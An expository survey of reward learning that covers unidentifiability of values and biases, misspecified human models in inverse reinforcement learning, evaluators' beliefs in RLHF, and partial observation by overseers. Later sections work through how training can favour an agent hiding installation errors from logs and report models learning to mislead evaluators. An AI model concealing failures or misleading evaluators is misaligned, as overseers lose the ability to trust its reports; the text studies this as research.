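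These reasons aren't decisive, because a pair can be the shortest description of the behaviour even if it contains facts that can't be inferred from that behaviour. For example, you can't tell from a list of the first million square numbers whether its author multiplied each number by itself or added up odd numbers, yet a program for either method is far shorter than the list. If brains compute actions from something like a set of wants and a set of shortcuts, the true pair could be the shortest.

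It might even win by a useful margin. Under the standard preference for simplicity, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so a rival that is 20 bits longer starts out about a million times less likely. The theorem allows a gap of that size if c is 20 or more. A NeurIPS 2018 reviewer of an earlier version of the paper complained that the constant could be large, which would make the result weak. The reviewer also objected that the paper hadn't justified its assumption about the true pair's complexity, but found Armstrong and Mindermann's reply convincing.

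If this objection is right, the claim in the paper's title is wrong, although the proofs still hold. But the objection depends on a guess about how brains work, and the gap is not guaranteed to favour the true pair.

Another objection is that the argument proves too much, because in physics, too, anyone can replace a theory with the statement that whatever the theory predicts simply happens. This does no harm when forecasting, since both versions make the same predictions. But the choice of explanation matters to someone helping the chess player, because equally accurate explanations of her moves would lead the helper to take opposite actions.

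### The assumptions people already make

People often agree when they infer someone's wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must therefore share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. The essay *Normative assumptions* defines a normative assumption as one that can distinguish between pairs of values and decision processes that produce the same behaviour. One example is the assumption that people's stated regrets are accurate.

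If the chess player groans and says she missed the bishop, this assumption favours the ordinary explanation that she made a mistake. Without it, the groan cannot show that she did, since a perfect planner who wanted to do exactly what she does, including groan, would behave the same way. Armstrong and Mindermann's learner already has every answer the person would give, so asking her adds no information. It still needs a rule for interpreting those answers. Trusting them is not always safe, because people lie and even the order of survey questions can change how they describe their own values.

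The theorem still holds, but its practical reach is limited because anyone who builds a learner can supply assumptions. RLHF usually assumes that overseers are Boltzmann-rational, which excludes perverse and indifferent ones. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes lowering β, the overseer's assumed reliability, wherever cognitive biases are likely to distort a comparison, though someone still has to decide where that is. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes the reverse approach, in which experimenters taught people a particular model of preference and their answers moved towards it.

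Assumptions also affect which biases scientists find. Psychologists often analyse choices in simple learning tasks with a model that learns at constant rates, and have concluded that people give too much weight to good news and to evidence that confirms their choices. *Bias or Optimality?* (2025) fitted the same model to simulated choices by an ideal learner with neither bias, and found both. An ideal learner adjusts its estimates less as evidence builds up, which can look like bias if the model assumes constant rates.

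In a 2020 talk, Armstrong said he hoped that psychology research could eventually supply most of the judgements about what counts as a bias. The obstacle then was that the research was "basically just text". Language models can now read that text, but the theorem still applies, because the models learn what counts as a mistake from people who have already made that judgement.

### Learning biases where the reward is known

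Researchers can identify a person's mistakes when they know for certain what the person's goal is. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a tennis player who is serving, whose reward researchers can take to be 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise. Knowing the reward makes it easier to infer the player's beliefs from their choices. Experimenters can also create such cases by paying people in lottery tickets, as Filan (2020) suggests in an interview with the AI researcher Rohin Shah. Two tickets give twice the chance of winning, so they should be worth exactly twice as much as one.

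Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a learner could identify biases on tasks with known rewards and then use them to infer unknown rewards. They simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. Some demonstrators planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, gave in to nearby temptations, or misjudged the risk of slipping. There were two versions of each kind, and one also made Boltzmann-style random errors.

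The learner used behaviour on 7,000 grids with known rewards to train a neural network to imitate the planner. It then kept the network fixed and searched for the rewards that best explained behaviour on 1,000 other grids. A second version had no known rewards, so it started with a network trained to plan perfectly and adjusted the network and the rewards together, assuming that people are close to rational.

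The team scored each method by how much true reward a perfect planner would collect by maximising the reward that method inferred, then averaged the scores over 12 kinds of demonstrator.

| What the learner relies on | Share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| Known rewards on 7,000 grids | 89.5% |
| Demonstrator close to rational, biases learned | 86.4% |
| Demonstrator Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
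| Demonstrator perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| Only that the planner is the same on every grid | 2.6% |

The learner in the last row had the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. It predicted the demonstrators' actions better than any other learner when the walls of a grid moved, but its inferred rewards were almost useless as a guide to what the demonstrators wanted. For perfectly rational demonstrators, it predicted 72% of actions correctly, compared with 62% for the learner with known rewards.

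Learning the planner reduced the reward earned, because a neural network plans less accurately than an exact calculation. With perfectly rational demonstrators, an exact planner earned 98.1% of the possible reward and the network with known rewards earned 86.9%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning biases, but their full results are more mixed. The exact planner did better for all six demonstrators without random errors, including the biased ones, but it earned less than 9% for two of those with random errors and averaged 71.9% overall.

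Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is about a learner that isn't given the rewards, so it doesn't apply to tasks where someone can supply them. Using a planner learned on those tasks for other tasks requires the normative assumption that people make the same kinds of mistakes on both. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people may have different rules of thumb for different tasks. For example, watching someone play chess for prize money may show how far ahead they look, but it won't show whether eating cake at midnight is a mistake or something they want.

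### Looking beyond behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which looking inside the decision-maker would help. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that loses only if he holds one particular pair of cards. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and expect to win because the odds favor her, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and expect to lose because he seems confident. Her call fits both rewards, even though they are exact opposites. If her thoughts were a readable program, an observer could check whether she judged Bob's hand from the cards or from his manner.

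This reply escapes the theorem because the learner has more than behaviour to go on. But someone must still work out which parts of a brain represent cards, confidence or wanting. In the 2020 talk, Armstrong showed a diagram of an agent whose knowledge and preferences both feed into its choice of action. Without the labels, an observer who knew all the connections still couldn't tell which part was which.

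Experiments on a person can also separate values from biases, if the learner starts with a rough model of the bias. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) proves that biased and unbiased users in different environments can remain indistinguishable forever if the learner observes only their actions and the bias is fixed. If the bias depends on what the user already believes, as confirmation bias does, a series of rounds with no reward can reveal it. The proof relies on a specific model of how users form beliefs. Without such a model, experiments would not help Armstrong and Mindermann's learner, which already has a full description of how the person would respond to each one.

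Other researchers also restrict the possible planners in advance. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that infers preferences and errors together from language models' choices in a game. Its list of possible errors includes repeating earlier moves, looking only one step ahead and random lapses. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) instead assumes that the person is still learning which actions bring reward.

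If a learner correctly models how a person plans, the person's mistakes can reveal more about their values than rational behaviour would. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a person must pass near a hole to reach either of two rewards. A rational person stays away from the hole regardless of which reward they prefer, so their behaviour doesn't reveal their preference. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward they value more.

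### Why modelling mistakes is the central difficulty

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), Paul Christiano imagines a learner with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any series of observations. The learner must find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. This is the "easy" version because real learners have limited data and computing power, but he still considers it wide open.

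The difficulty comes from wanting the learner to surpass the person. A perfect model of a chess player's behaviour can only reproduce it, including the moves that lose her queen. To play better than she does, a machine needs a model of her mistakes to tell which parts of her behaviour to keep and which to discard. That model therefore determines everything the machine does differently from her. Engineers usually choose between models by how well they predict, but better predictions of her moves don't show which ones she would want to take back.

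This argument doesn't depend on how anyone measures simplicity, so it would hold even if Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture about the true pair were false. Christiano also questions their first premise. Human decisions come from many interacting processes, and a better understanding of the brain might show that what a person really wants isn't well defined.

Christiano makes an exception for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, where people act almost rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. The exception doesn't cover broader tasks like designing a city or running a company. Learning from comparisons extends it to tasks that people can judge better than they can perform, because the learner no longer has to copy their actions. But the learner still needs a model of their mistakes in judgement. If overseers consistently prefer confident wrong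 answers to hesitant right ones, a learner that assumes they are Boltzmann-rational can't treat this as a mistake. As Shah told Filan, it would have to invent some reason why people wanted the wrong answers.

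## What a wrong model of the human does to the learned reward

A learner can't tell from behaviour alone what people want and what they do by mistake, so every learning method assumes some model of how people choose. No such model is exactly right, and in the worst case a tiny error in it can lead to a learned reward that is the opposite of what the person wants. Experiments suggest that small errors usually do less harm than this, but that large ones can make a learner perform worse than one that ignores people's behaviour.

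### What it means to tolerate a wrong model

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat a model of a person as a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. Armstrong and Mindermann's planners are functions of this kind. Let g be the way the person really acts and f the way the learner assumes they act. If the true reward is R, the learner sees the policy g(R) and looks for a reward R′ that would produce the same policy under its own assumption:

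f(R′) = g(R)

The model f is robust to the error if every R′ that solves this equation is equivalent to R. Two rewards can count as equivalent if they have the same best policies or, more strictly, if they rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate also require that f would give an equivalent reward if it were correct, and that the person never does anything f rules out. The learner has unlimited data, so any failure comes from the model.

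The Boltzmann-rational model tolerates any error in β, the person's assumed reliability. Suppose a person has β = 2 and the learner assumes β = 1. The learner can explain the person's choices by doubling every reward, which doesn't change the ranking of policies. (It does matter if training includes a KL penalty, because doubling the learned reward has the same effect as halving λ.)

If the ranking of all policies has to be right, the model can be wrong only in this way, and a single β must still describe the person everywhere. The earlier example of accuracy and clarity broke that condition because overseers were less reliable about one quality than the other. If only the best policies have to be identified correctly, the person can make any pattern of mistakes, provided that in every situation they take each action sometimes and the best action most often. A chess player who reliably overlooks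 bishops doesn't meet this condition, because in some positions her most likely move is a blunder.

A learner that assumes a person always chooses perfectly treats everything the person does as the best choice, so it infers a reward that makes every mistake optimal.

### Impatience read as a preference

Most models also include a discount factor and a description of how the environment responds to actions. Skalse and Abate proved that for a broad class of models, including the Boltzmann-rational one, an error in either can lead to a learned reward whose best policies are wrong.

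Suppose a person can have a snack now, worth 6 to them, or cook a meal, worth 10 but ready one step later. They are impatient, with a discount factor of 0.5, so the meal counts for only 5 today. With β = 1, the gap of 1 leads them to choose the snack 73% of the time. A learner that knows what the snack is worth, but assumes a discount factor of 0.9, works backwards from the same 73%:

6 − 0.9 × meal = 1, so meal = 5.56

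The learned reward ranks the snack above the meal, although the person chose the snack out of impatience. A machine acting on this reward would serve the snack even if both were ready at once, even though the person would then choose the meal 98% of the time.

In this example, a smaller error does less harm. A learner that assumed a discount factor of 0.51 would value the meal at 9.80. But *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) proves that small errors aren't guaranteed to have small effects, although its authors, Skalse and Abate, had presumed in 2023 that they generally would. The proof uses a distance between rewards that is 0 if two rewards rank all policies identically, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. In any environment where actions make a difference, a learner can't guarantee a distance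 below 0.5 between the learned reward and the true one, however close the assumed discount factor is to the true one.

The proof uses bonuses that a person receives now and pays back later, like loans. Suppose someone can borrow 900 and repay 1,000 one step later. At a discount factor of 0.90 the loan is worth 900 − 0.90 × 1,000 = 0, and at 0.89 it is worth 10. Suppose the person's discount factor is 0.89, and their dislike of being in debt lowers the loan's value to them by 5. The loan is then worth 10 − 5 = 5 to them, so they take it 99% of the time.

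Suppose the learner is given the correct value of the money to this person but assumes a discount factor of 0.90. At that discount factor the money has a net value of zero, so the learner infers that the person gets 5 points of reward from being in debt. A machine acting on that reward would put them in debt even when they gained nothing from it. With ten times as much money, an error of 0.001 in the discount factor would have the same effect.

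The damage therefore depends on large rewards that almost cancel out. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards can remove the problem. For example, if only one event carries any reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are best. But a restriction helps only if the true reward satisfies it.

Wrong assumptions about how the environment works also distort the learned reward. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery grid on which a step to the right lands straight right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability. Suppose Ann gets a reward of 1 for each of these three moves, while Bob gets −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Moves to the left have the opposite values. A step to the right is worth 1 on average to both, since (−1 + 2 + 2) / 3 = 1, so they behave identically. A learner that assumes the grid isn't slippery will infer that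 both get a positive reward for moving straight right, when Bob's reward for that move is −1.

Skalse and Abate also proved that if a model's predicted behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, even a slight difference between predicted and real behaviour can reverse the inferred ranking of policies. Someone who barely prefers tea to coffee acts almost exactly like someone who barely prefers coffee to tea, so a small error can confuse the two. This result is less worrying than the one about discounting, because a person who is almost indifferent loses little from a wrong choice. The distance between rewards doesn't reflect how small this loss is, because it rescales the rewards to the same size before comparing them.

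Real errors in the discount factor are unlikely to be as small as 0.01. Skalse and Abate mention that published estimates of how people discount vary widely, and a single discount factor may not describe people at all. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they cite extensive evidence that people discount hyperbolically, meaning steeply over short delays and gently over long ones. Such a person might choose a snack now over a meal in one step, but switch to the meal if both were ten steps further away. No fixed discount factor produces that switch. Skalse and Abate prove in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) that such behaviour generally doesn't reveal enough about the reward to identify the best policy.

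### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They measure error in the human model as the KL divergence between the person's real behaviour and the model's predictions, and error in the reward as the squared distance between the parameters of the true and inferred rewards.

Hong and colleagues begin with a negative result for tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any model of the human and any set of demonstrations, they construct a hypothetical person who acts almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward is far from the inferred one, with a squared error more than half the largest possible. This person is unusually likely to take the exact actions in the demonstrations, but not actions that are almost the same. If a demonstration shows the steering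 wheel at 31.4 degrees, this person is drawn to 31.4 degrees but not to 31.3 or 31.5. Hong and colleagues consider such a bias unlikely in practice.

Their positive result assumes that the model's fit to the demonstrations gets worse at an increasing rate as the reward moves away from the best-fitting one. The technical name for this condition is strong log-concavity, and a constant c measures how sharply the fit worsens. The reward error then has a limit:

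average squared error ≤ (2 / c) × KL(person ‖ model)

With unlimited data, the model's fit at the true reward falls short of a perfect fit by exactly the KL divergence, so no other reward can improve the fit by more than that. A reward at distance d from the best-fitting one fits worse by at least (c / 2) × d². The squared distance between the true and best-fitting rewards is therefore at most 2/c times the KL divergence, so halving the bound on the distance requires cutting the divergence to a quarter.

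For short-sighted people, Hong and colleagues also limit the divergence itself. If γ₁ and γ₂ are the true and assumed discount factors,

KL ≤ 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

The two teams reach such different conclusions partly because the limit given by this formula grows with the size of the rewards. With two actions, discount factors of 0.89 and 0.90, and rewards no larger than 1, the limit is 3.6. With rewards as large as 1,000, as in the loan example, it is about 3,600, which guarantees almost nothing. Skalse and Abate's theorem about discounting allows rewards of any size. Hong and colleagues also assume that exactly one reward fits the data best, whereas Skalse and Abate's proofs use the fact that many rewards can fit equally well.

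Skalse and Abate object that the log-concavity assumption is false in most real cases, and that Hong and colleagues don't establish when it normally holds. They also criticise the measure of distance, because doubling a reward changes its values without changing any decision. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that log-concavity can fail even in simple tasks, such as a nine-square grid where moving up is best if an unknown reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

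In the experiments, small errors in the model of the human led to small errors in the learned reward on both tasks, with no sudden failures. In the first task, simulated people on a small grid could stop at a nearby square worth 1 or take a longer route past lava to a goal worth 3, and the learner had to infer the value of the goal. Some of the simulated people underestimated the 30% chance of slipping, and others were short-sighted. In the second, the learner watched a player of the computer game Lunar Lander and had to infer where the player was trying to land.

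The team also recorded 10 real people playing Lunar Lander and trained a model to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. At first the learner assumed a near-perfect player. The team then changed that assumption in steps towards the imitation model, and the error in the inferred landing site fell as the assumption became more accurate. This result is encouraging, but every experiment had only one unknown number, which leaves little room for different rewards to produce the same behaviour.

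### What a biased teacher can reveal

Larger errors are more damaging. *Human irrationality* describes simulations of people with various biases in 20 small random environments, each with 64 possible rewards. Learners that treated these people as Boltzmann-rational could do worse than if they had ignored the behaviour and kept their initial beliefs. In one grid example, a short-sighted person heads for a small reward nearby because they don't look far enough ahead to consider a larger one. The learner concludes that the person values the small reward almost as much as the larger one, which is the same mistake as in the snack example.

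A rough model of the bias was often enough to avoid the worst results. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann-rationality. Modeling short-sightedness also helped even when the formula was wrong, as when the learner assumed a low discount factor for a person who actually looks a fixed number of steps ahead.

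The earlier example of the person walking near a hole showed that a correctly modelled bias can reveal more about a person's reward than rational behaviour does. In the random environments, every kind of bias except a distorted sense of gains and losses did this at some strength. A driving simulation shows why. A driver merges into traffic, and the learner must work out which of four possible rewards the driver has, including how much they care about speed.

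| How far the driver plans ahead | Typical probability the learner gives the true reward | Normalised return from using the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 50% | 0.94 |
| 5 steps | 44% | 0.98 |
| 7 steps | 25% | 0.86 |

The last column comes from a different inference method. The driver who plans 7 steps ahead merges between the other two cars whatever their reward, so the learner does no better than guessing at random among four options. A driver who plans only 3 or 5 steps ahead behaves differently depending on their reward. If they care a lot about speed, they leave the road to overtake the car in front, and otherwise they merge. Boltzmann-rational mistakes are informative for a similar reason.

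The learners in these comparisons knew the exact form and strength of the bias. Nobody knows this about real people, and *Human irrationality* acknowledges that a learner needs a precise model to benefit from a bias. A rough model mainly helps the learner avoid bad inferences.

### What evaluators believe about the agent

If a chatbot's whole answer gets a single reward, an error in the discount factor can't distort that reward. But when people compare short clips of a longer task, their choices may depend on what they expect to happen after the clip ends. The standard model of comparisons adds up only the rewards within each clip. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* that people also consider how capable they think the agent is.

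In one example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The short road is better for a perfect driver, but the long road is better for a driver who might go over the edge. Two evaluators who want the same thing may therefore prefer different clips if they disagree about how good the driver is.

Dandekar and colleagues keep the Boltzmann formula but replace the return of each clip with a sum of *advantages*. An action's advantage is the average return if the imagined agent takes over after that action, minus the average return if the agent makes that choice as well. Suppose a safe action earns 0, while a risky one leads to a choice between winning 10 and losing 10. An evaluator who expects perfect play will prefer the risky action. If the trained agent then makes the losing choice 60% of the time, the risky action earns an average of 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2,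 and the evaluator's preference has made the agent worse.

Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal belief about how well the agent will play as the one that leads evaluators to give the comparisons that produce the best policy after training. If evaluators give unlimited, error-free comparisons and the agent can learn any policy, the ideal belief is that the agent will play perfectly. If comparisons are limited or the agent is less capable, a different belief may be better.

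They then limit the cost of a wrong belief. Suppose an evaluator's estimate of the value of one action in one state differs from the ideal by δ. With a discount factor of γ,

return after training ≥ best achievable return − δ / (1 − γ)

If δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, training loses at most 5 points of return. The theorem assumes that each clip shows a single action, that comparisons contain no random errors, and that the trained policy is consistent with every comparison. The proof also assumes that the values under the ideal belief match what the trained policy achieves, which the definition of an ideal belief doesn't guarantee. The formula is therefore more useful as a guide to how errors grow with task length than as a guarantee for real systems.

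In simulations, Dandekar and colleagues varied the evaluators' beliefs about the agent. The trained policy usually did best when these beliefs were closest to the ideal, and it was often a mistake for evaluators to assume the agent was perfect.

They also tested whether real people's comparisons depend on such beliefs. They used simple interventions to influence how capable participants thought the agent was, and found a statistically significant change in participants' preferences. This is evidence that beliefs about the agent matter, though the effect could still be small.

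These beliefs can mislead a learner even if evaluators see everything in the clip correctly. An evaluator who expects the car to drive badly will prefer the long road. A learner that uses the standard model will infer that the evaluator dislikes the cliff road itself, and the car may keep avoiding it after its driving has improved. Developers could tell evaluators how capable the agent is, and the study suggests that this would affect their answers. But the ideal belief depends on how well the agent will perform after training, which developers don't know when they collect the comparisons.

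## When the overseer sees only part of what happened

People who judge an AI system's work often see only a record of it, such as a log, a summary or a finished answer, and have to guess the rest. For example, someone who rates an answer that a chatbot wrote after searching the web doesn't see the pages the chatbot read. Training on such judgements favours behaviour that leaves a good-looking record, which can differ from good behaviour even if the overseer wants the right things and reasons carefully about what they see.

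### Judging by a belief

Lang and colleagues add one ingredient to the Boltzmann-rational overseer. After seeing a record o, the overseer holds a belief B(s | o), which gives the probability that each possible run s produced it. They judge the record by the average return they expect under that belief:

apparent return of o = Σ B(s | o) × G(s)

They then choose between two records using the usual formula, with apparent returns in place of true ones. The belief doesn't have to be reasonable, but its probabilities must add up to 1.

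A standard learner assumes that the overseer saw both runs in full. If the same run always leaves the same record, a learner given unlimited comparisons learns the apparent return of every run, up to a constant. Reinforcement learning then finds the policy with the highest average apparent return.

Lang and colleagues describe an unrealistic overseer who avoids the problem. This overseer knows exactly which policy produced the runs and reasons perfectly about how the environment works. They could calculate the policy's average return without seeing any of the runs, so their apparent returns are right on average. Real overseers have to guess what the policy tends to do, and training keeps changing the policy.

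### An installation that fails silently

Suppose an agent has earned 1 point by installing the drivers for a graphics card, and can now try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running calculations on the card. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The overseer reads only the log. The agent can add a few characters to its command to discard error messages, so that a failure leaves no trace in the log while a success appears as usual. The overseer dislikes hidden failures, so they subtract 6 points instead of 5.

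When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the agent may have stopped after the drivers, for a return of 1. Or it may have tried, failed and hidden the error, for a return of 1 − 5 − 1 = −5. Let h be the probability that the overseer gives to a hidden failure. The apparent return of the silent log is then

(1 − h) × 1 + h × (−5) = 1 − 6h

With h = 50%, the silent log looks worth −2. If the installation succeeds half the time, the agent's three options compare as follows.

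| After installing the drivers | Average true return | Average apparent return |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Try CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Hiding errors looks one point better to the overseer than logging them, although it is actually half a point worse. Training therefore produces an agent that hides errors.

This overseer already thinks a silent log is as likely as not to conceal a failure. But a visible failure has a return of 1 − 5 = −4, while a silent log has an expected return of 1 − 6h, where h is the probability the overseer assigns to a hidden failure. Training therefore favours honest logging only if the overseer is more than 83% sure that a silent log conceals a failure. In general, the threshold is 5 / (5 + r), where r is the extra penalty for hiding a failure. The more the overseer minds hidden failures, the lower the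 threshold, and with r = 5 it falls to 50%. In simulations, the trained policy switched between hiding failures and logging them honestly exactly where this formula predicts.

More suspicion can create a different problem. Suppose the CUDA installation succeeds only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after installing the drivers and take its 1 point. An overseer with h = 90% values the resulting silent log at 1 − 5.4 = −4.4. Trying CUDA with full logging has a true return of 0.1 × 11 − 0.9 × 4 = −2.5, which the overseer estimates correctly. Training therefore favours attempting an installation that will probably fail, because the full log shows that the agent isn't hiding an error.

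Making the overseer more or less suspicious of silent logs doesn't fix this case. If the agent tries CUDA with errors hidden and fails, the log is the same as if it had stopped, but if it succeeds, the log is better. Hiding errors therefore looks better on average than stopping.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues measure the overseer's misjudgement of each run with two quantities:

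overestimation error = max(0, apparent return − true return)

underestimation error = max(0, true return − apparent return)

They average both errors over the runs a policy produces and compare the policy with the one that has the highest true return. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimation error and its apparent return are both higher than the best policy's. It shows *overjustification* if its average underestimation error and its true return are both lower than the best policy's. Neither definition requires the system to intend anything.

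Hiding CUDA errors is deceptive inflation. It raises the average overestimation error from 0 to 1.5, the difference between 4.5 and 3.0 in the table. The doomed installation is overjustification, because it removes an underestimation error of 5.4 but lowers the true return by 3.5 points. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends a weekly meeting going through last week's work in detail. The supervisor is better informed, but there is no time left to discuss what to do next.

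Their main theorem, which connects the two failures to training, assumes that the same run always leaves the same record. If one policy has the highest apparent return but not the highest true return, and another has the highest true return but not the highest apparent return, then the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both compared with the second.

The proof starts from the fact that, for any run, the apparent return minus the true return equals the overestimation error minus the underestimation error. The same holds for the averages. Moving from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises the apparent return and lowers the true return, which widens the gap between them. The gap can widen only if the average overestimation error rises or the average underestimation error falls. Higher overestimation error together with the higher apparent return is deceptive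 inflation, and lower underestimation error together with the lower true return is overjustification.

The theorem describes the form a failure takes, but not how often failures happen or how serious they are. It also applies to direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains a policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model, because that method optimises the same apparent return.

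A second example shows that there may be no belief that works well for the overseer. An agent has earned 1 point by installing the programming language Python, and can earn another 5 by adding a package called NumPy. A failed attempt loses 1 point and always appears in the log. A success normally leaves no message, but the agent can choose a verbose setting that records it in a long log, which deducts 1 point because the overseer has to read it. With a 50% chance of success, the quiet installation is best, with an average return of 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 0 = 3.

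Here a silent log means that the agent either succeeded quietly or never tried. An overseer who puts 90% on quiet success values the silent log at 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5, so training produces an agent that installs Python and stops. An overseer who puts only 10% on quiet success values it at 1.5, so training favors the verbose installation, which averages 2.5. Training never favors the quiet installation, whatever the overseer believes. Half the time it leaves the same log as stopping, and the other half it leaves a visible failure, so on average it always looks worse than stopping.

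### What stays ambiguous when the beliefs are known

The learner in these examples interprets feedback as if the overseer had seen everything. An obvious fix is to specify what the overseer believes and have the learner infer the true returns from the apparent ones. Lang and colleagues show exactly when this inference is possible.

The returns of all possible runs form a list G, and the overseer's beliefs form a table B with one row for each record and one column for each run. Their product, B·G, gives the apparent returns. If a list D satisfies B·D = 0, adding it to the true returns changes neither the apparent returns nor the overseer's answers. D matters only if some assignment of rewards to states could produce it, because the learner knows that returns are sums of such rewards. The lists that meet both conditions make up the *ambiguity*. Even with unlimited comparisons and perfect knowledge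 of the beliefs, the learner can find the returns only up to a constant and an element of the ambiguity.

The CUDA example contains a dangerous ambiguity. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent's command would have discarded errors. Suppose the overseer considers the two equally likely after a success. The true reward is 10 for either kind of success, but the overseer's answers reveal only the average of the two. A reward of 30 for success with errors hidden and −10 for success with errors logged also averages 10, so it fits the answers equally well, and an agent trained on it would hide errors. This ambiguity can change which policy is best in the same environment, unlike the ambiguity that remains under full observation. Lang and colleagues construct a case where a reward that fits the known beliefs leads to worse behaviour than ignoring the beliefs.

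In the NumPy example the ambiguity vanishes, because the learner can find the return of stopping after Python from other runs:

1. Take the return of installing Python and then visibly failing to install NumPy, which is 0.
2. Subtract the return of visibly failing without having installed Python, which is −1.
3. Add the return of doing nothing at all, which is 0.

The failures cancel and leave 1, the value of installing Python and stopping. If the overseer assigns a 10% probability to a quiet success and values the silent log at 1.5, then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × x = 1.5, and the learner correctly computes the return of a quiet success as x = 6.

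Nobody knows another person's beliefs exactly, so it matters what happens when the learner has them slightly wrong. Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity and the error in the assumed beliefs is small enough,

error in the inferred returns ≤ ρ × (size of the true returns) × Q

where ρ is a limit on the error in the beliefs, and Q depends on how clearly different returns show up in the overseer's answers. Halving ρ halves the limit.

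However, Q can be large. If the learner in the NumPy example assumes 11% instead of 10%, it values a quiet success at 5.55 and still picks the right policy. If the overseer instead puts only 1% on quiet success and the learner assumes 2%, the silent log looks worth 1.05 to the overseer, so the learner values a quiet success at 3.5 and chooses the verbose installation. The learner's assumption is off by one percentage point in both cases, but the error does more harm in the second because the overseer's answers hardly depend on what a quiet success is worth.

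Lang and colleagues also tested the repair on a simulated overseer in four versions of the two examples. They fitted rewards to the overseer's exact choice probabilities, first with the standard method and then with the overseer's beliefs built in.

| Task and chance of success | Overseer's belief about a silent log | Standard RLHF | Beliefs modelled | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Hide errors | Hide errors | Log errors |
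| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Log errors | Stop | Stop |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% quiet success | Stop | Install quietly | Install quietly |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% quiet success | Install verbosely | Install quietly | Install quietly |

Modelling the overseer's beliefs recovered the best policy in three of the four cases. But the CUDA task is ambiguous in both versions, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the second row to luck. Only the NumPy results support the method, and they came from a learner that knew the overseer's beliefs perfectly.

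Applying the method to people would be much harder, because beliefs vary from person to person and nobody forms a belief about every detail of a computer's state. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling people's expectations about the few features that affect the reward. They also mention combining judgements of partial records with some judgements of complete ones, which take more effort to collect, and letting overseers question the system about what they can't see. Questioning the system would require a way to get truthful answers, which they describe as an unsolved problem.

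### Evaluators misled after training

An overseer who is short of time can miss as much as one who is missing a log. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran what they call the first systematic study of whether ordinary RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. They chose two tasks where they could check the answers independently, and compared evaluators' accuracy before and after the model's RLHF training.

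In the first task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or pieces of words, and evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second task, a model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests. The team hired 35 experienced readers for the first task and 10 programming students for the second, and paid them more for correct verdicts. Each group judged answers to 250 questions without knowing whether an answer came from the base policy or the trained one.

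For question answering, the team trained one model on a reward fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments, and another on a general reward fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. They had too few human judgements of programs to fit a reward, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study mostly relied on a few simple tests. The rule's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, close to the 0.63 between evaluators.

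| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved of the trained models' answers more often, but those answers were hardly more likely to be correct. The last column covers only questions that both the base and trained models got wrong, so a change in which questions the models failed can't explain the rise.

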